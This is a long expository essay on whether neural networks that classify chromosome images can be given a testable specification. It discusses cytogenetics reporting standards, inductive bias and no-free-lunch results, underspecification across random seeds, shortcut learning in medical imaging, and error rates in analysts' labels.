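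In three further cases, the laboratory found abnormal cells in a sample from the placenta but later found only normal cells in the amniotic fluid, probably because the abnormality was confined to the placenta. "Faulty" correctly described the first sample but apparently not the fetus, so without a second test, even a flawless reading of the images would have misled the parents.

The harm of a missed fault relative to a false alarm also varies between patients. A missed balanced translocation matters a great deal to a couple planning another pregnancy but may hardly matter to someone who will have no more children, so no single threshold for reporting a fault suits both.

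### What the professional standards settle

The profession has had most success in standardising how results are written. The International System for Human Cytogenomic Nomenclature, or ISCN, sets the rules for writing a karyotype. The karyotype of a woman with an extra chromosome 21 is written 47,XX,+21. The harmless inversion mentioned above is written inv(9)(p11q13), where p and q are the short and long arms of chromosome 9 and the numbers after them identify the bands where it broke. A committee elected by specialists maintains the system. According to Karger's *ISCN Online*, the latest edition is from 2024 and work on a 2028 edition is under way.

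This part of the task resembles the motor's control law. Once two people agree about what is in the cell, they can derive the notation from the rules and check each other's result. They nearly always succeed, but *Conventional Cytogenetic Analysis of Constitutional Abnormalities* (2025), a review of 20 years of proficiency tests, records two cases in which laboratories could not reach a consensus on the notation.

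ACMG also defines several terms exactly. "Counting" a cell means counting its chromosomes that have a centromere, and "analysing" it means evaluating every chromosome along its whole length. For a blood sample, a laboratory must count at least 20 cells, analyse 5 of them and arrange 2 as full karyotypes, and at least two qualified people must perform or evaluate the analysis. An inspector can check from the laboratory's records whether it met these requirements.

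But under the same document, each laboratory should write its own rules on how many cells to examine for each type of abnormality, and "uniformity among laboratories is not required". In the introduction to its *Technical Standards for Clinical Genetics Laboratories*, the ACMG describes its standards as voluntary and minimal, and tells geneticists to apply their own professional judgement to the individual patient. The US federal rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires laboratories to use ISCN, but asks only for "appropriate" resolution and an "adequate number" of karyotypes. A developer citing a standard must also give its date, because the ACMG's *Section E6.1-6.6 Technical Standards*, approved in November 2023, supersedes the 2018 edition's part on blood cancers.

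This flexibility is reasonable for people treating patients. An analyst who knows that a child's father carries a particular translocation can look for it in a few cells, and a rule requiring 50 cells would waste time. The flexibility is much less useful to a software tester who needs one right answer for each input.

The standards are least specific about the examination itself. Silva and colleagues require the analyst to compare the two members of every pair band by band, but they do not define a missing band in terms of brightness and width. ISCN includes drawings of the standard band patterns, but actual chromosomes are bent, unevenly stained and compressed to different degrees, and analysts learn from experience which differences to ignore.

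A programmer could try to write the comparison as a program that traces the middle of each chromosome, records the brightness along that line, and reports a missing band if a dark stretch in one chromosome has no counterpart in its partner. But the two chromosomes of a pair often differ slightly in length, so the program would first have to stretch one to match the other. A deletion also makes a chromosome shorter, so too much stretching would hide the deletion. The programmer would have to set limits on stretching and on differences in brightness, then add exceptions for the harmless variants.

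The result would be definite, and in that sense a rigid specification, but not yet a trusted one. Reviewers would have no independent reason to accept a stretching limit of 8% over one of 12%. They would have to try both on images that analysts had already judged and see which agreed better with those judgements. The motor's engineers, by contrast, could calculate from the motor's equation whether a gain was acceptable.

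### Why nobody writes the rest

In a July 1992 Usenet discussion about whether neural networks could be reliable, Robert Lambert, who worked on computer vision at the University of Strathclyde, suggested why developers lack a complete specification. He argued in *Correctness of NNs* (1992) that claiming a network is completely reliable requires knowing every possible input. But if people know every input and the right response to each, the easiest solution is a look-up table. In his view, the point of a network was to derive a response from only a subset of the inputs.

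If the developers had a complete rule for judging from the laboratory's images whether a chromosome is faulty, they could run that rule as their program and would not need to train a neural network.

William Armstrong, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta whose warnings about network reliability had started the discussion, replied the next day in *Re: Correctness of NNs* (Armstrong, 1992). He accepted the point about look-up tables in theory but not in practice. A grid of 32 by 32 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible images, a 309-digit number, and no table that large could exist in the physical universe. For even a small chromosome image, of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

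So a table cannot be used, and any practical system has to generalise from what it has stored. Armstrong still proposed a specification, in which the output for a new input is satisfactory if it differs by no more than a stated amount from the output for a neighbouring input. He also objected to relying on test cases alone, because a table containing only those cases would pass every test but could be wrong for every other input.

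His proposal is useful, but it specifies little of the chromosome task. One could reasonably require that a slight change in the brightness of a few pixels make little difference to the probability of a fault. But one could also turn a picture of a normal chromosome into one with a missing band by fading the band in small steps, and at some step the verdict has to change. The closeness rule limits how abruptly the probability may change, but doesn't determine where "normal" should become "faulty". Even a network that gave every image a probability of 0.5 would satisfy it.

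Lambert's argument is also weaker than it seems, because a specification can be complete without showing anyone how to compute the answer. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given large number may be extremely hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. A learned system could be valuable for such a task, and its users could check every answer it gave. For ACAS Xu, engineers had the full table and still trained networks because the table took up too much memory.

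The argument does apply to chromosomes, because checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. To check the verdict "band missing", an analyst has to look at the same image and make the same judgement. A microarray can sometimes settle the matter, but it measures the patient's DNA and does not give reviewers a rule to apply to the image.

Laboratories have written down the rules that people can state, such as those for the number of cells and the notation, and an ordinary program can apply them. The network is left mostly with the part of the task that nobody knows how to state as rules.

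### The comparison with pedestrians

Developers of automated vehicles have a similar problem with "detect pedestrians". They have to decide whether "pedestrian" covers someone on a scooter, a child in a pushchair, a person lying in the road or a life-size figure on a poster. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. If they had written out what "pedestrian" should include, they might well have noticed the omission.

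The vehicle's developers are better off in one respect, because they do not ultimately need to know what a pedestrian is. They can require the vehicle not to hit anything of roughly human size. They can state that requirement in metres and seconds, and calculate the stopping distance from the vehicle's speed and brakes. The definition can also be broad. Braking for a poster is a nuisance and can cause a rear-end collision, but it is usually better than failing to brake for a person.

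The laboratory cannot avoid the definition in the same way, because the classification is its product. Parents may make decisions based on that classification, so a broad definition of "faulty" could do great harm.

### Instructions that a model can read

When Morgan and Austin wrote in 1995, the instruction "recognise faulty chromosomes" was only for people, and the network received only images and labels. Many current models accept text together with images, so a laboratory could give one the images from a patient's sample and several pages of rules on which variants to ignore, how many cells to count, what share of abnormal cells to report and when to decline.

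This is an improvement because reviewers can read such a text before anyone runs the model and find gaps and contradictions in it, as they could in the motor's control law. If the laboratory changes its reporting threshold from 3% to 10%, someone can edit a sentence instead of relabelling an archive. Most of the decisions described above can be written down in the same way, and there seems to be no good reason to leave them implicit in labels if the model can accept written instructions.

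If the laboratory supplies only the short instruction, it leaves open questions such as whether a balanced translocation counts as a fault and how to treat one abnormal cell in 20. The model still has to produce a verdict, and users cannot tell from the verdict alone how it handled these questions. They can ask the model to explain its interpretation, but the explanation is another output of the same network, so they would need evidence that it matches what the model does with the images.

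A long and careful text can specify what the model should do, but someone still has to check whether the model does it. The text is one more input to the model, and an assessor cannot trace its effect through the weights as one can trace a control law through code.

A tester can easily check whether a model follows the counting rule by inventing thousands of patients, each with a list of cells already marked as normal or abnormal, and comparing the model's results with those of a short conventional program. But a laboratory can use that program for the counting, and needs the model to decide whether a band is missing. Even in the most detailed written instruction, the laboratory can only tell the model to look for a missing band. To check the model's answers, it has to compare them with analysts' labels for the same images.

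## Why labelled examples do not determine the task

The laboratory could also try to use the analysts' labels as the specification. Analysts make mistakes, but even if every label were correct, they would not determine what the network should output for an unlabelled image.

### Counting the rules that fit

If an analyst describes each chromosome by answering ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is bent or whether a particular band is visible, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. Even if the laboratory had the correct label for 900 of them, far better coverage than any real archive of images could have, each of the remaining 124 could be faulty or normal. So 2¹²⁴ different rules, or about 2 × 10³⁷, would agree with every known label.

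Keeping some examples back as a test set does not reduce this number. If the developers train on 800 examples and test on the other 100, 2¹²⁴ rules still get all 900 right. Each newly labelled combination halves the number, so 50 more would leave 2⁷⁴, a 23-digit number.

A smaller case shows what these rules might look like. Suppose images differ in only two ways: a band may be missing, and the stain may be dark or pale. In the archive, every faulty chromosome has a missing band and a dark stain, and every normal one has all its bands and a pale stain. Four rules fit:

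| Call it faulty if | Band missing, dark stain (in archive) | All bands, pale stain (in archive) | Band missing, pale stain | All bands, dark stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a band is missing | Faulty | Normal | Faulty | Normal |
| the stain is dark | Faulty | Normal | Normal | Faulty |
| both are true | Faulty | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| either is true | Faulty | Normal | Faulty | Faulty |

The content of the examples can matter much more than their number. A million more images like those in the archive would not help to choose among the four rules, because they would repeat the same two combinations. But one image of a normal chromosome with a dark stain would rule out two of the rules.

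### Why training still produces one rule

A trained network gives an output for every input, so something besides the examples, called the learner's inductive bias, must select one rule from all those that fit. Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that every learner needs one. A learner without one would keep every rule that fits the labels and classify each new input by majority vote. In the ten-question example, exactly half of the 2¹²⁴ rules classify any given unlabelled combination as faulty and half as normal. The vote is always a tie, so this learner can only repeat labels it has already seen.

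A network's bias comes from its architecture, its starting weights, the optimisation algorithm and when training stops. Developers can also add bias on purpose. Paven gives the example of character recognition, where a program can centre each character before the network receives it. The character's position then cannot affect the network's output, and the network needs fewer examples. A laboratory could similarly turn every chromosome upright. Reviewers can read and approve a step like this, but most of the training method's bias was there before anyone thought of using the method on chromosomes.

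A strong bias can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a learner considers N rules and sees m examples, drawn at random from the same population as the cases it will meet later. The chance that some rule with an error rate above ε nevertheless fits all the examples is at most

N·(1 − ε)ᵐ

If the learner considers only rules that depend on the answer to one of the ten questions, there are 20 possible rules, two for each question, because "yes" could indicate either "faulty" or "normal". With 757 examples, the developers can be 99% confident that a rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most 1%. If the learner considers all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, the same formula gives about 71,000 examples, many times the number of possible inputs. Paven describes more general results of this kind, known as probably approximately correct learning, and warns that they often require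 more data than is practical to collect.

The guarantee covers the error rate only for cases drawn in the same way as the examples. If dark stains and missing bands always occur together in that population, the rule "the stain is dark" has an error rate of zero and satisfies the guarantee. The laboratory would discover the problem only when it changed its stain.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

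David Wolpert proved a general version of the tied vote in 1996. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen inputs across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. In the ten-question example, any learner would get 62 of the 124 unlabelled combinations right on average.

The reason is easier to see in a formula. Let P(f) be the probability that f is the true rule, and a(f) the share of unseen inputs that the learner gets right if it is. The expected accuracy is

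A = Σ P(f)·a(f)

where the sum covers every rule. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), calls this kind of expression an inner product, and uses it to explain that a learner's success depends on how well its preferences match the problems that actually occur. If all rules are equally probable, A is one half for every learner.

This also applies to the common practice of comparing several learning methods on held-out examples and choosing the one that does best. Wolpert compares this with choosing the method that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two policies do equally well, so anyone who prefers choosing the best is making an assumption about which problems occur.

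It is reasonable to assume that some rules are more probable than others. If all rules were equally probable, two chromosomes that differed in one irrelevant detail would be as likely to have different labels as the same one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real problems share much structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it well. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued that a general preference for simple rules is enough for every problem with some structure, without special knowledge of the subject.

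Developers can also collect evidence about this for their own task. If all rules were equally probable, a score of 100 out of 124 on unseen combinations would be almost seven standard deviations above the average. A network that scores this high has very probably learned some real regularity.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) reject the sceptical conclusion that all learning algorithms equally lack justification, but accept the more modest lesson that every procedure which works from data alone must have a bias. This lesson seems right. The theorems show that a laboratory's grounds for trusting a chromosome network on a new image cannot come from the labels alone, though they give no reason to expect the network to fail.

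### Between and beyond the examples

Engineers often trust a network between its examples (interpolation) and distrust it beyond them (extrapolation). This rule can fail even with one input. If the examples are at 2 and 10, the network may well be more accurate at 11, which is beyond the examples but only one unit from the nearest, than at 6, which is between them but four units from each.

Paven therefore defines the two terms by data density, so that a network interpolates where the training examples are dense and extrapolates where they are sparse. He admits that there is no sharp boundary between dense and sparse, and suggests that "degree of interpolation" might be a better term. His definition has some mathematical support for networks that predict a quantity, because the uncertainty of their predictions is roughly inversely proportional to the density of nearby examples. Researchers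 had proved this for one family of models and observed it in multi-layer perceptrons. Paven found no comparable result for networks that classify, which are the kind the chromosome laboratory needs.

With many inputs, it is hard even to define "between". Suppose the short chromosomes in an archive all have dark stains and the long ones all have pale stains. A short, pale chromosome is within the range of both length and stain, but it resembles none of the examples. Averaging does not help either, because the pixel-by-pixel average of a straight chromosome and a bent one looks like a double exposure rather than a slightly bent chromosome.

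The examples also become more thinly spread as the number of inputs grows, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Paven divides the range of each input into ten equal parts. One input gives 10 boxes and two give 100, but ten give 10 billion, so 10,000 examples could occupy at most one box in a million. Larger boxes are not much use, because the examples inside them are hardly close together. If the examples are evenly spread over ten inputs, a box that contains 1% of them must cover 63% of the range of every input (0.01 to the power 1/10).

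Most combinations of pixel values look like television static, and pictures of chromosomes occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. This is a large part of why networks can learn from images at all. But nobody can write down where that part begins and ends, so the laboratory has no simple way to check whether a new image is inside it.

A multi-layer perceptron has no built-in warning that an input is unfamiliar, but a radial basis function network, the other main type that Paven studied, has a partial one. Each of its hidden nodes usually responds only to inputs close to a particular point. If every node responds weakly, the input is probably far from the training data, and the software can report the output as unreliable.

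### Networks with the same test score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks trained on the same examples can differ in practice. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out examples from the same source. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

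To detect underspecification, researchers trained the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They then gave the networks stress tests, which are sets of inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way.

One experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had learned from another collection, JFT-300M, before training on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

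| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images. If those scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst copies were about ten percentage points apart. A copy's ordinary test score barely predicted how well it would do on the altered images, so a developer could not have relied on that score to choose the most robust copy.

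Most of the lost accuracy, however, was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, whereas accuracy varied by a few points between seeds. The common loss is a familiar effect of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training and test sets. The smaller variation between seeds is better evidence that the examples had not determined the behaviour, because the developers had changed nothing they would normally regard as part of the task.

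D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical images. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The networks' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). When the researchers compared two of the networks in detail, the relation between predicted probability and actual disease was nearly identical for the four familiar camera types but clearly different for the fifth. Their results for ten networks that classify skin conditions were weaker. The variation in accuracy was hard to explain by chance for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and they describe that analysis as exploratory.

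An experiment with text shows that networks can get the same answers right for different reasons. The networks had to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers measured how closely each network's choices followed the actual share of women in various occupations, which is irrelevant to the grammar. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was largely unrelated to accuracy.

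Later work has treated the seed as a practical problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence before claiming that one model beats another, because two copies of the same model can differ significantly. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined whether the seeds that made models most resistant to small input changes on one test set also did so on a second. They did for handwritten digits, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but the correlation fell as low as 31.1% for the Mars Frost data set, so choosing a lucky seed may not help with new images.

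### Hospital marks and surgical ink

Two medical studies from 2018 and 2019 show what a network can learn instead of the intended task. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

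The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The high score on the pooled images is misleading. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The pooled test is easier because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking the images only by hospital, without looking for any sign of disease, gave a score of 0.861.

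A network could easily do this, because X-rays carry many traces of their origin. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The markers that show the patient's left or right side were among the influential features.

That result shows only that the information was available, but a further experiment is better evidence that the pneumonia networks used it. The researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how common pneumonia was in each half. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on its own test set. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score improved on its own test set but not on the Indiana images. Only 39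 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the scores on them are imprecise. In two of the five main comparisons, performance did not fall significantly at another hospital.

The other study concerned melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how such ink affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe, using three sets of images of 130 lesions each. D'Amour and colleagues cite the study as finding that the network relied strongly on the ink.

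Ink is a different problem from the random seed. A doctor's decision to mark a mole may reflect things the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's history. In an archive of such photographs, the ink is real evidence of cancer, and the network with the lowest possible error rate would use it. Training on more images from the same source would only make the network rely on the ink more. But the ink is useless when the network is supposed to help the doctor decide whether a mole is suspicious in the first place.

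Researchers have since found many more such cues, which they call shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several, including the make of MRI scanner and the site where an X-ray was taken, and notes that networks can use cues that people cannot see. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits chest X-rays to test for shortcuts. Tests with this program showed that many publicly available networks relied on signs of one disease when they were supposed to detect another. Adding the edited images to the training data removed this shortcut.

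The evidence on chest drains has become less clear. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain is a sign that somebody has already made the diagnosis. Earlier researchers found an AUC of 0.940 for images with drains and 0.770 for images without, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). Pedersen and colleagues used MedCLIP, a network already trained on large collections of medical images and text, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812.

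The newer network may still rely on drains. If all the images in a group show a drain, looking for the drain does not help to rank them, so a network could rely heavily on drains and still have similar scores in both groups. The labels were also poor. Of five images that another network had labelled as having no drain, the researchers found that three had one. Pedersen and colleagues interpret their results as showing signs of shortcuts, and advise caution because of the quality of the data.

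Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which overlapped with the first but continued to January 2022.

### What a chromosome network might learn

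The chest X-ray results suggest how a chromosome network could go wrong, although the cases below are hypothetical. Suppose a developer combines 1,000 images from a referral centre, 30% of which show faulty chromosomes, with 1,000 from a screening laboratory, where 1% do. The two sites use different stains and cameras. A network that identified only which site each image came from, and ignored the chromosomes, would have an AUC of about 0.78 on new images from the same two sites.

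A single laboratory could create similar problems. Analysts who notice something odd may photograph that cell again, with better focus or at a higher magnification, to get a good picture for the report. The network could then learn to treat sharpness as a sign of a fault. The European guidelines could encourage the opposite error, because they require a better image for reporting a normal result than for confirming a wrong number of chromosomes. In an archive that follows them, blurred images could show faulty chromosomes more often than sharp ones.

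Either network could do well on held-out images from the same archive and would probably also learn something about the bands, so its errors might be few and hard to notice. They would appear when the laboratory bought a new camera or began to photograph every cell with equal care.

The laboratory can test for a suspected cue. It could photograph the same cells with two cameras and see whether the network's classification changes, or collect normal cells with the dark stain, as in the two-feature example. Such tests are cheap and worth doing, but each covers only a cue that somebody has thought of. An analyst who has learned to ignore the background of an image may not think of it as a possible cue.

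### How far large data sets and pretraining help

Learning from examples is more reliable than this may suggest. The counting argument also applies to people, since a trainee analyst sees a limited number of chromosomes and vast numbers of rules fit what the trainee has seen. Laboratories can still train analysts, so the argument does not prove that generalising from examples is impossible.

Networks often generalise well, and more data and pretraining clearly help. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, the pretrained BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test in the table. On pixelated images, BiT scored 55.5% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Two copies of BiT gave different answers for 25% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 51% for two copies of ResNet-50. Varied data also weakens accidental links between a cue and a label. If an archive includes dark and pale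 stains from dozens of laboratories, with faulty and normal cells in similar proportions everywhere, the stain no longer helps a network tell faulty cells from normal ones.

Labelled examples cannot logically determine a network's behaviour, but in practice they may come close, at least for inputs that resemble them. It is therefore wrong to claim that a network trained only on examples has no better than an even chance of being right on new inputs. A laboratory with good results on varied data has reason to expect more good results.

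Pretraining doesn't turn the labelled examples into a specification. It supplies a better inductive bias, but that bias comes from another huge collection of examples, and no chromosome specialist has approved it as a standard for chromosomes. Pretraining also doesn't fully determine what a network learns. On images with altered contrast, the copies of BiT, which is pretrained, varied more than the copies of ResNet-50. The ten eye-disease networks also started from a pretrained network, yet they differed on images from the unfamiliar camera.

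On a computer that repeats every step exactly, the labelled examples, the network's architecture, the training program and the random seed together determine the output for every possible image. But they are useless as a specification for judging the network, because they define the right output as whatever the trained network produces. The network would meet such a specification even if it called every chromosome with a dark stain faulty.

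## Whether the labels and the test results can be trusted

The analysts' labels could still be good enough for testing a network if they are correct and there are enough of them. Someone would first have to review them, as they would a written specification.

### Reviewing a rule and reviewing an archive

A reviewer can read all of the motor's control law and check it for gaps and contradictions, but an archive of 50,000 labelled chromosome images contains no written rules to check. Reviewing the images at one minute each would take an analyst more than 800 hours and would produce a second opinion on every image, but not a rule that anyone could approve.

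In practice, reviewers check a random sample of the labels. If they find no mistakes in 500, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.6% of all the labels are wrong (the calculation is explained below). The archive could still contain 300 wrong labels, and the reviewers would not know which ones.

Contradictory labels are also hard to find. A computer can list identical images with different labels, but two images of the same fault are never identical, and deciding whether their differences matter is the task the network is meant to learn. To find gaps, reviewers need a list of the faults the archive should contain. Somebody has to write that list, because the archive contains only the faults that happened to turn up.

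### Data as a new kind of specification

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues proposed in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) that certifiers should treat the data as "a new type of specification". They see a network's specification as a combination of conventional written rules, such as traffic law, and examples that implicitly specify the rest. Certifiers normally check that a specification is valid, so under this proposal they should also check the data, for instance to make sure the examples for an automated car contain no risky driving.

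Cheng and colleagues studied networks that suggest manoeuvres on a motorway. Each network receives 84 inputs, which describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. One safety rule was that a network must never suggest a large sideways speed to the left when there is a vehicle on the left. The researchers confirmed that no training example broke this rule, then trained several networks of different sizes on the same data. A verification program calculated the largest leftward speed that each network could suggest with a vehicle on the left. These maximum speeds ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second, and the researchers were surprised that not all the networks were guaranteed to follow the rule.

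Calling the data a specification helps because it makes somebody responsible for approving the data. But the experiment suggests that approving data achieves less than approving a written rule. Valid data did not ensure a safe network, because a network trained on examples without risky driving can still suggest it in situations the examples do not cover. Cheng and colleagues could check the data only because they already had a written rule about positions and speeds, which they used to judge both the examples and the networks.

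A chromosome laboratory can use rules for some label checks. If the label is 47,XX,+21, a program can confirm that the image contains 47 chromosomes. The laboratory has no rule for checking the label "band missing", so it has to ask another analyst.

### How often labels are wrong

Even labels for everyday pictures contain mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used test sets. A program picked out labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and people then checked them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet.

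For chromosomes, the most reassuring figures come from proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends the same images to many laboratories. *Conventional Cytogenetic Analysis of Constitutional Abnormalities* covers 184 cases from 2003 to 2022, and laboratories reached at least 80% agreement on recognising the abnormality in all but two. Vanderscheldon, Sukov and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 tumour cases from the same programme in *Conventional Cytogenetic Analysis of Solid Tumor Abnormalities*, and all of them reached 80%.

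The conditions were favourable, though, because the organisers chose the cells and supplied a short clinical history. None of the 21 tumour cases was normal, so that series could not measure false alarms. A case can also reach 80% agreement when a fifth of the laboratories are wrong. In one kidney tumour, a piece was missing from the middle of a chromosome arm, but 32 of 208 laboratories reported that the end was missing. The organisers accepted this as recognising the abnormality. A developer could accept it too for a network that only has to separate faulty from normal chromosomes, but about 15% of those labels would be wrong for a network that has to name the fault.

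In Italy's national scheme, laboratories submit cases from their own work for assessment. *The Italian National External Quality Assessment Program in Cytogenetics* (de Stefano, Floridia and colleagues, 2018) reports that from 2013 to 2016 assessors rated 11% of laboratories as poor performers in prenatal testing, 9% in postnatal testing and 23% in blood cancer. Few of these failures came from misreading chromosomes. By 2016 the assessors found no karyotype errors in the prenatal and postnatal cases, and the most frequent serious mistake was incorrect notation. In blood cancer, the share of poor performers rose from 19% in 2013 to 38% in 2015, after new guidelines changed how assessors judged the interpretation, then fell to 11% in 2016. The laboratories' skill is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time.

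Analysts disagree more often about fine distinctions. Pires, França and colleagues (2026), in *The role of satellite DNA-enriched heterochromatic variants in reproductive disorders*, asked two cytogeneticists to judge the size of certain variable regions in 455 people, using a written method. For four of the chromosomes, for example, the analyst compares the region with the short arm of chromosome 16 in the same cell and gives it a level from 0 to 5. The two analysts had practised on 30 cases, but they still disagreed about 36 of the 455 people (7.9%). In the practice cases, one analyst differed from their own earlier reading once and the other twice.

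These size variants are probably harder to judge than most faults, so 8% is too high an estimate of disagreement over chromosome labels in general. Written rules did not ensure agreement here, since two trained people applied the same explicit scoring method and still disagreed about one person in 13. They settled each case by examining more cells together, so anyone who used only the final labels would not know which ones had been in doubt.

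Developers who copy their labels from reports also miss whatever the reports leave out, such as harmless variants. The laboratory described in *Frequency and Distribution of Incidental Chromosomal Abnormalities Detected by Peripheral Blood Karyotyping* does not report any abnormality that appears in only one cell.

### Grading a network with the labels that define its task

Suppose the analysts regularly overlook a certain small deletion, which appears in 20 of the 1,000 test images, and have labelled all 20 as normal. The training set contains the same mistake, so the network learns to call such images normal and scores 100%. A better network that recognised the deletion would score 98%.

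The test is circular because the same analysts' judgement defines the task and grades the result. It therefore measures how well the network imitates the analysts. That is useful to know, since a laboratory may be happy with software that works as well as its staff, but the test cannot reveal a mistake that the staff and the network share.

Tests of human analysts have a similar weakness. According to Vanderscheldon and colleagues, the organisers define the right answer as the one that most laboratories give. They grade a case only if at least 80% of a group of 15 reference laboratories give that answer, or at least 80% of all participants give an acceptable one. In the Italian scheme, the assessors vote if they cannot agree. These methods are good at finding a laboratory that disagrees with the rest, but they cannot find an error that most laboratories make.

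If developers test a network only on images the analysts agreed about, they leave out many of the hardest images, which raises the network's score. A laboratory that uses the network will still have to deal with such images.

### Checking labels by another method

Laboratories can partly avoid the circularity by using a reference standard, an independent method or judgement that they treat as the truth when they evaluate a test. For chromosomes, the three main methods are microarrays, fluorescent probes and optical genome mapping. A fluorescent probe is a piece of DNA carrying a dye that sticks to one matching sequence in the cell, so an analyst can count and locate the glowing spots. Optical genome mapping marks a short sequence wherever it occurs along very long DNA molecules, photographs the molecules and compares the spacing of the marks with that of a normal genome.

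*The accuracy and real resolution of karyotyping technique in detecting chromosomal aberrations* (2025) checks karyotyping against sequencing or microarray. The patients carried balanced rearrangements and were having their embryos tested before pregnancy. If an embryo inherits an unbalanced set of pieces, the gain or loss begins where the parent's chromosome broke. The researchers located these points by sequencing or microarray and compared them with the bands that two trained technicians had named from the parents' chromosomes.

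Only 289 of the 735 breakpoints, or 39%, were in the band that the technicians had named. The researchers judged 73 of the 404 karyotypes, or 18%, to be accurate. The errors concern the position of a break, and the technicians had worked with fairly coarse images of about 400 bands. The study cannot measure how often analysts overlook a rearrangement, because everyone in it already had a known one. More opinions on the same images might not have revealed the errors of position.

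Each of these methods misses some faults. Microarrays have replaced karyotyping in most contexts, according to the UK's National School of Healthcare Science. Laboratories still use karyotyping to investigate infertility and repeated miscarriage, partly because microarrays miss balanced rearrangements. Microarrays are therefore least useful for checking labels of the faults that doctors still need a karyotype to find. Optical mapping can find many balanced rearrangements, but it has trouble with breaks in the repetitive DNA around a chromosome's centromere.

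A fluorescent probe shows only what the laboratory chose to test for, and somebody has to interpret the spots. *The Relevance of External Quality Assessment for Molecular Testing*, a paper on a lung cancer test, reports "considerable inter-observer variability" even for this simpler kind of reading. Microarrays seem more consistent. Akkari, Conlin and colleagues (2025) reviewed proficiency tests from 2011 to 2021 and found that laboratories had remained highly proficient.

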